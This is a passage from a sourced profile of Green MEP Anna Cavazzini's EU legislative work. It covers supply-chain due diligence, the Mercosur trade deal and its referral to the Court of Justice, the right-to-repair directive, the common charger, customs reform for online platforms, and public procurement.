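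The other law, the due diligence directive, covers how companies behave, whereas the forced-labour ban covers individual products. Large companies must look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their business partners, prevent or end what they find, and help put right any harm they caused. The rapporteur was Lara Wolters, a Dutch Social Democrat. Cavazzini told her party in 2023 that she had helped to get the law under way. She also predicted that human rights crimes in supply chains would soon "der Vergangenheit angehören" (be a thing of the past).

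Critics of the directive object first to its cost. A manufacturer can have thousands of suppliers, and large companies tend to pass their duties on by sending long questionnaires to smaller firms that the law does not cover. Competitors that sell little in Europe avoid the expense. A company may also leave a poor country where it sees a high risk of abuse, which does not help the workers there. Supporters answer that the directive lets companies start with the gravest risks and treats ending a contract as a last resort. The text does provide for both, but a company with cautious lawyers may still prefer to leave.

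The directive adopted in 2024 was to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting it back in a package known as the sustainability omnibus. The version that Parliament approved on 16 December 2025, by 428 votes to 218, raises these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It also drops the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the common EU rules on when victims can sue for damages. Companies have to comply from July 2029, two years after the original deadline for the first group of companies.

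Greens/EFA voted against these cuts too. Cavazzini declared eight meetings on due diligence, supply chains or the omnibus between December 2024 and September 2025. Most were with organisations that wanted a strong law, such as Germanwatch, Oxfam and Anti-Slavery International. She also met companies, including the chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely and the energy group Vattenfall. The complaints about paperwork justified simpler procedures and some limits on questionnaires, but they did not require the EU to exempt a company with 4,000 employees, which can afford a compliance department.

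The EU also came under pressure from the United States. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, it promised that the due diligence directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and that it would address American producers' concerns about the deforestation law. From November 2025 Cavazzini was the Greens' shadow rapporteur on a regulation to lower EU duties on American goods under the same deal. The deal helped to weaken standards that she wanted trade policy to enforce.

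### The EU-Mercosur agreement

Cavazzini's longest dispute over a single agreement concerns the EU's trade deal with Mercosur, the South American bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The deal would lower tariffs on many goods, including European cars and chemicals and South American farm products. Negotiators first reached an agreement in 2019, after twenty years of talks. Lange (2026), the German Social Democrat who chairs INTA, recalls that in 2020 Parliament made clear it could not ratify the text as it stood because of concerns about deforestation.

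Cavazzini welcomed that decision. In Greens/EFA's *EU-Mercosur agreement*, she said the deal would increase deforestation in the Amazon and add millions of tonnes of CO2 emissions. She did not believe that "declarations of intent or other tricks" could fix it.

The negotiators reopened parts of the text and concluded a new version in December 2024. It allows one side to suspend the agreement if the other leaves the Paris climate agreement, and it includes commitments against deforestation. Cavazzini's group, Greens/EFA, set out its objections that month in *The EU-Mercosur free trade agreement* (2024), subtitled "still unacceptable". Cavazzini declared two meetings on Mercosur, in November 2024 and September 2025, both with critics of the deal, among them Greenpeace, the Catholic aid agency Misereor and the European Trade Justice Coalition.

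The case for the agreement has become stronger since 2019. The United States has raised tariffs, and Europe wants to depend less on China, so it needs other partners. Refusing the deal would not by itself save much forest, because China already buys most of Brazil's soya exports and demands far less in return. Spisak (2026) argued in *The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition* that the EU can negotiate ambitious agreements but is poorly equipped to build the domestic coalitions needed to ratify them.

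The two sides signed the agreement on 17 January 2026. Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether it was compatible with the EU treaties. According to a briefing by the German Green delegation, the Grüne Europadelegation's *Kurzbriefing zur Überweisung des EU-Mercosur-Abkommens an den EuGH* (2026), the initiative came from Greens/EFA. The MEPs wanted the court to examine three points:

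- whether the Commission could split off the trade part of the agreement and so avoid a vote on it in national parliaments;
- whether a "rebalancing" clause was lawful, under which Mercosur countries could seek compensation if a new EU measure, for example on deforestation, hurt their exports;
- whether lighter checks on farm imports breached the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a risk before the science is certain.

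The rebalancing clause matters most of these to Cavazzini's programme. If Brazil could obtain compensation for the effects of the deforestation law, the EU would in effect be penalised for setting conditions on access to its market. Defenders of the agreement can reply that exporting countries deserve some protection if the rules change after they have made concessions.

Greens/EFA split 36 to 12, with one abstention, on whether to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on the Mercosur deal, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026). Eight of the twelve German Greens voted for the request. Neither DW's *Germany's Green Party under pressure over Mercosur vote* (2026) nor osna.fm's *German Greens Lash Out at EU Delegates Over Mercosur Decision* names the eight, but Cavazzini was probably one of them, given her long opposition to the deal.

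The German party leadership was furious. Its co-chair Franziska Brantner had tried until the last moment to win the MEPs over, DW reported, and she later called the vote a mistake. Katharina Dröge, who co-chairs the Greens in the German parliament, said that supporting the agreement was necessary for geopolitical reasons. Winfried Kretschmann, then the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, whose economy depends largely on exports, said the vote sent a "fatal signal" that Europe was incapable of acting.

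The critics also objected that the MEPs had voted with the far right. Two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, supplied 96 of the 334 votes for the referral, which would have failed without them. German Greens had insisted for years that democratic parties must not build majorities with the far right. In its briefing, the delegation called the majority accidental and correctly pointed out that more conservatives than Greens had voted for the referral (43 EPP members, compared with 36 from Greens/EFA). It also complained that the EPP had refused for weeks to negotiate a joint text. But the Greens had started the initiative and knew the result would be close. Three months later, their negotiators attacked the EPP for siding with the far right on the AI Act.

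Within days the delegation changed its position. Its leader, Erik Marquardt, said that "what happened should not have happened" and that most of the German Greens would vote to ratify the agreement, though his statement does not commit Cavazzini personally.

DW wrote that the eight had "all but scuppered" the deal, but this proved wrong. The briefing had argued that the EU could still apply the trade part provisionally, and the EU has done so since 1 May 2026. However, ratification by Parliament is on hold, and the court's review may take up to two years, according to OSW's *Delay of EU-Mercosur deal sparks discontent in Berlin* (2026). The German parliament approved the wider partnership agreement on 13 November (Hausding, *Ja zum Partnerschaftsabkommen der EU mit den Mercosur-Staaten*, 2026).

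A new agreement with Mexico passed much more easily. The Commission presented it on the same day as the Mercosur deal, in September 2025, and Cavazzini became the Greens' shadow rapporteur on it in April 2026. Parliament approved it in July 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament backs modernised EU-Mexico partnership and easier trade* (2026). The agreement still lets foreign investors bypass the ordinary courts when they sue governments, but their cases go to a permanent court with appointed judges and a right of appeal. This avoids some of the faults she found in the Energy Charter Treaty.

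## Consumer products: repair, chargers, customs and public purchasing

Cavazzini argues that product rules can both save consumers money and cut waste, because people who keep a product longer buy and throw away less. She promised the Saxon Greens a right to repair in 2018. When Parliament passed one in April 2024, she said in Greens/EFA's *MEPs adopt Ecodesign and Right to Repair Regulations* (2024) that repair would save resources, lower people's costs and create local jobs, and that companies like Apple would "no longer dictate the lifespan of our products".

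The European Parliament's *Right to repair* cites Commission estimates that consumers lose about €12 billion a year by replacing goods instead of repairing them, and that discarding products too early creates 35 million tonnes of waste. The loss averages about €27 a year per EU resident.

But people save this money only if repairs are cheap enough. Cavazzini cited research that people repair a product only when this costs 30 to 40 percent less than buying a new one. If a new washing machine costs €400, the repair could cost no more than €240 to €280, including labour. The law's success therefore depends heavily on repair prices, which it regulates only loosely.

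### The right to repair

The Commission proposed the directive in March 2023. IMCO was in charge of it, with Repasi as rapporteur and Cavazzini as shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA, so in this case she negotiated the content as well as chairing the committee.

EU law makes sellers responsible for defects for at least two years after a sale. If a product fails in that time, the buyer can normally choose between repair and replacement. The directive extends the guarantee by 12 months for buyers who choose repair, whatever the type of consumer good.

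After the guarantee expires, manufacturers must still repair certain products on request, free or for a reasonable price, and within a reasonable time. They cannot refuse just because the repair is uneconomic or because somebody else has repaired the device before. They must also supply spare parts and tools for five to ten years after they stop making the product, depending on its type, according to Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026).

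Manufacturers of these products may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repairs. A company cannot, for example, program a phone to reject a working second-hand screen. The European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods* explains that the rule has an exception for "legitimate and objective factors", and companies will probably test how broadly it applies.

Cavazzini had wanted a good deal more. She tabled 74 amendments, which Parltrack's *Activities of Anna CAVAZZINI related to 2023/0083(COD)* reproduces.

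| Subject | Her amendments | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee after a repair | Two new years from the repair | 12 months added to the original period |
| Time allowed for a repair | At most 15 days | "Reasonable" |
| Price after the guarantee | "Affordable" | "Reasonable" |
| Products that makers must repair | All those under the EU's ecodesign and battery laws | A list of products with specific repair rules |
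| Defects under guarantee | Repair comes first | The consumer chooses |
| Ban on obstructing repair | All products, no exceptions | Listed products, with exceptions |
| Help with repair costs | Financial and tax incentives | At least one measure, which can be an information campaign |
| Maximum fine | At least 4 percent of turnover in the country | Left to member states |
| Time to pass national laws | 12 months | 24 months |

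Some of her demands became law, including the right of independent repairers to use second-hand and 3D-printed parts and the ban on refusing a repair for purely economic reasons. She cannot take sole credit, since Repasi's draft was already ambitious on spare parts and the Left group supported it too.

Cavazzini's proposal for a two-year guarantee starting from the repair was dropped before the talks with the governments began. In Greens/EFA's *Parliament wants to make repairs simpler, faster & cheaper*, from November 2023, she said that Parliament would fight for one extra year. The loss was smaller than it looks, because her amendment would have given longer cover only to products repaired after their first year. If a product breaks after three months, her amendment would have covered it until month 27, while the directive covers it until month 36.

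The main objections came up in a committee debate in July 2023, described in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteur René Repasi strengthens proposal for directive*. Schwab, for the EPP, did not want to go beyond the EU's ecodesign rules, which govern how companies design products, and ruled out extending the law to vehicles and batteries. His position has some logic, because a manufacturer can hardly repair a device it glued shut years ago. Cavazzini replied that the new ecodesign regulation would take years to implement. Schwab mostly got his way. The law left out cars, although the duty will cover batteries for e-bikes and e-scooters from February 2027.

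The liberals of Renew worried about the cost to small firms. The final text makes a standard form for repair quotes optional, which spares small repair shops some paperwork. The Commission wanted sellers to repair whenever this cost no more than a replacement, and Cavazzini wanted to go further. Adam Bielan, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, insisted that consumers must be able to choose between repair and replacement, and the directive lets them. Cavazzini's plan would have prevented more waste, but someone with a faulty new laptop would have had to wait for a repair they did not want.

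The committee adopted its position by 38 votes to 2, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods*, and the full Parliament passed the final text by 584 to 3, with 14 abstentions. Cavazzini called the law "a true revolution" and spoke of the end of throwaway culture, which was premature. Like Parliament's press service, she named vacuum cleaners among the products that manufacturers would have to repair. They are on the directive's list, but the ecodesign regulation it refers to contains no repair requirements for them, so the entry has no effect, as the campaign coalition Right to Repair Europe (2026) points out. This rather supports her warning about waiting for ecodesign rules.

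The duty to repair covers washing machines, dishwashers, tumble dryers, fridges, screens, phones and tablets, among other things. The Commission added household space heaters in July 2026. The duty still does not cover toasters, headphones or most other everyday products.

### After the deadline

Member states had until 31 July 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Right to Repair Europe reported that, as of 30 July, only a handful had told the Commission they had done so.

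Germany's law took effect on 23 July and goes further than the directive. It treats repairability as part of a product's normal quality, so a buyer may be able to claim a replacement or damages because a device cannot be repaired. Italy was late, according to Il Foglio's *Whilst America is at loggerheads, Europe is making progress* (2026). Spain was still working on its law at the end of August.

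Under the directive, a European website for finding repairers should be fully running in January 2028, and governments have until July 2029 to report which measure they have chosen to promote repair.

The vague wording on price may matter more than these delays. Il Foglio expects multinationals to exploit it, perhaps by selling extended warranties before the original ones expire. National courts and authorities will have to decide what price is reasonable. Companies do not always follow even precise rules. Smartphone makers have had to publish repair information since June 2025, but a year later it was still missing for 80 percent of smartphones, according to Right to Repair Europe.

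### The common charger

The common charger law requires phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and similar devices sold in the EU since 28 December 2024 to have a USB-C port if they charge by cable. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026. Shops must also let buyers choose a device without a charger. The rapporteur was Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, and Cavazzini was the Greens' shadow rapporteur. Parliament passed the law in October 2022 by 602 votes to 13, with 8 abstentions.

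Apple, which used its own connector on iPhones, argued that a compulsory standard would stifle innovation. The objection is reasonable, since manufacturers now cannot replace USB-C with a better plug until the Commission updates the rules. But the industry had already had more than ten years to agree on one connector voluntarily and had not fully succeeded.

Apple switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023. The company had said publicly that it would have to comply with the EU law, so the switch is good evidence that the law worked, even outside Europe.

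The law's main benefit is probably convenience, as the evidence that it saves money and reduces waste is weaker. Before the law passed, the Commission estimated that people could save up to €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, or about 55 cents per inhabitant. It put the waste from discarded and unused chargers at 11,000 tonnes a year, compared with some five million tonnes of electronic waste that EU countries collect. These were forecasts, and the switch may have added to the waste in the first years as people threw out their old cables.

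### Customs reform and online platforms

One of Cavazzini's repair amendments would have required online marketplaces to arrange repairs when a manufacturer outside the EU had no importer or other representative inside it. The directive does not include this rule, but the customs reform agreed on 26 March 2026 applies much the same idea to product safety and customs duties.

A wholesaler that imports toys is responsible for their safety, but when a parent orders a toy from Temu or Shein, the parcel comes straight from China and the parent is legally the importer. Jeannette Baljeu, who negotiated the reform for the liberals, called this "fundamentally flawed" in ALDE Party's *Renew Europe*, since consumers cannot check whether a product meets EU rules. This arrangement also leaves the authorities with no company in Europe to hold responsible.

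Under the reform, the seller or platform becomes the importer, according to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*. It must give customs officers data on the goods, pay the duties and ensure that the products comply with EU law. It must also have an office in the EU or a representative there that customs authorities have vetted, so that it cannot use a shell company to avoid responsibility.

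Companies that repeatedly break the rules face fines of 1 to 6 percent of the value of the goods they imported into the EU in the previous twelve months. A platform with imports of €5 billion would risk a fine of €50 million to €300 million.

The EU will also charge a handling fee on each item sent directly to a consumer from outside the bloc. The Commission sets the amount and reviews it every two years, and under the deal member states must start collecting it by 1 November 2026. Goods that arrive in bulk at a warehouse in the EU get a lower rate, because customs officers can check one large shipment more easily than thousands of parcels. RTÉ's *EU agrees to fine online platforms importing unsafe products* describes a separate €3 charge that the EU planned to introduce in July 2026, when it would also abolish the duty exemption for parcels worth less than €150.

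The negotiators made the importer pay the fee so that the cost would not fall on consumers. Platforms can still raise their prices, however, so shoppers will probably bear part of it. In this case, product rules make some purchases more expensive in exchange for safety. In 2025, 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU, about 16 million a day. Customs officers, who also have to enforce the forced-labour and deforestation rules, can open very few of them. In *EU Customs reform to help curb dangerous products sold online* (2026), BEUC welcomed the deal but asked for more staff, tools and money. A shared database is meant to help officers pick out suspicious shipments, but it will not be compulsory until 2034.

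The rapporteur was Dirk Gotink, a Dutch Christian Democrat. Cavazzini had told the Saxon Greens in 2023 that she wanted to take on this reform. She oversaw it as committee chair but was not her group's shadow rapporteur in the current term. Parliament was due to vote on the final text on 16 September 2026, two days after the debate, according to Renew Europe's *Custom reform* (2026).

She also represented Parliament in choosing the host city for the new EU Customs Authority, which will run the database and coordinate national customs offices. Nine cities applied. Parliament and Council separately drew up identical shortlists, and Lille beat Rome by 36 votes to 18 after four rounds of voting, Eunews (2026) reported. Table.Media's *EU customs reform* (2026) names her in its photo caption about the decision. Her own preference is not known.

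### The visit to China

Cavazzini led the MEPs who travelled to Beijing and Shanghai from 31 March to 2 April 2026, days after the customs deal. The nine members, including Gotink and Schwab, formed Parliament's first official delegation to China in eight years, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs travel to China for first visit in eight years*. They met legislators, the minister for market regulation, customs officials, and representatives of Alibaba, Shein and Temu. About 91 percent of the small parcels reaching the EU come from China.

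At the end she said the group had come "to explain our rules in person", and that dangerous toys had to be off the market before they reached children. She wanted "rapid improvements". Parliament announced no commitments from the companies or the Chinese authorities.

Emma Belmonte, an analyst of China's relations with the EU, was sceptical of the visit in China Observers' *European Parliament Trips*. She wrote that Beijing hopes to win MEPs over to a softer line than the Commission's, that Chinese publications presented the visit as a diplomatic success, and that MEPs still describe such talks as "speaking to a wall". Soon after the visit, Younous Omarjee, a French vice-president of the Parliament, made a private trip and met a far more senior Chinese leader than the delegation had. Belmonte's point about poor coordination is fair, though Cavazzini could hardly have prevented a colleague's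 private trip. The visit probably helped the MEPs understand the platforms, but fines are more likely to change how the companies behave.

### Public purchasing

Public authorities spend about 15 percent of the EU's GDP on goods, services and building work. Cavazzini wants them to consider social and environmental criteria as well as price, in keeping with her 2018 programme. More than 60 percent of public contracts have gone to the cheapest offer, according to ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026). A city that picks the cheapest cleaning company may be choosing the one that pays its cleaners least. It may also lose money over time if it buys cheap equipment that uses more electricity and soon needs replacing.

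In 2025 she was the Greens' shadow rapporteur on a report about public procurement. The rapporteur was Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR group. Parliament adopted the non-binding report on 9 September with 432 votes in favour. It asked the Commission for less bureaucracy and more legal certainty, but also for wider use of social and sustainability criteria. The same month, she discussed green purchasing at an event announced in Bruegel's *Towards a Green Procurement Union*.

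Business groups put simplicity and competition first. Markus Beyrer, director general of the employers' federation BusinessEurope, warned in the federation's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) that procurement is "not a cure-all for every strategic challenge". Each extra criterion means more documents, which a large company can produce more easily than a small one. If fewer firms bid, the public may pay more. A buyer can also word social or green conditions to suit a local favourite. This is a good argument for using a few standard criteria that are easy to check, but a weaker one for deciding on price alone.

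On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation to replace the three main directives. Jones Day (2026) explains that companies would have to submit the same documents only once and could bid across the EU through any connected national platform. The number of procedures would fall from five to three. The Commission expects these changes to save €650 million a year in administrative costs (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*). That is less than 0.1% of what public authorities spend, so how they choose between bids matters far more.

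The proposal goes some way towards Cavazzini's position on that question. Buyers would normally look for the best ratio of price to quality, and quality would count for at least 30 percent of the score, or 50 percent in labour-intensive contracts. But "quality" includes technical features, staff qualifications, innovation and a preference for European products as well as social and environmental criteria. A coalition of NGOs, unions and businesses objects in the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) that all of these compete for the same points. A buyer could therefore meet the 30 percent minimum without giving any points for lower emissions or better wages.

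Cavazzini's view of the proposal is unclear, but her earlier work suggests she would welcome the move away from the lowest price and want a guaranteed share for social and environmental criteria. Parliament and Council can still add such a share, though her current term as chair will probably end well before they agree on a text.
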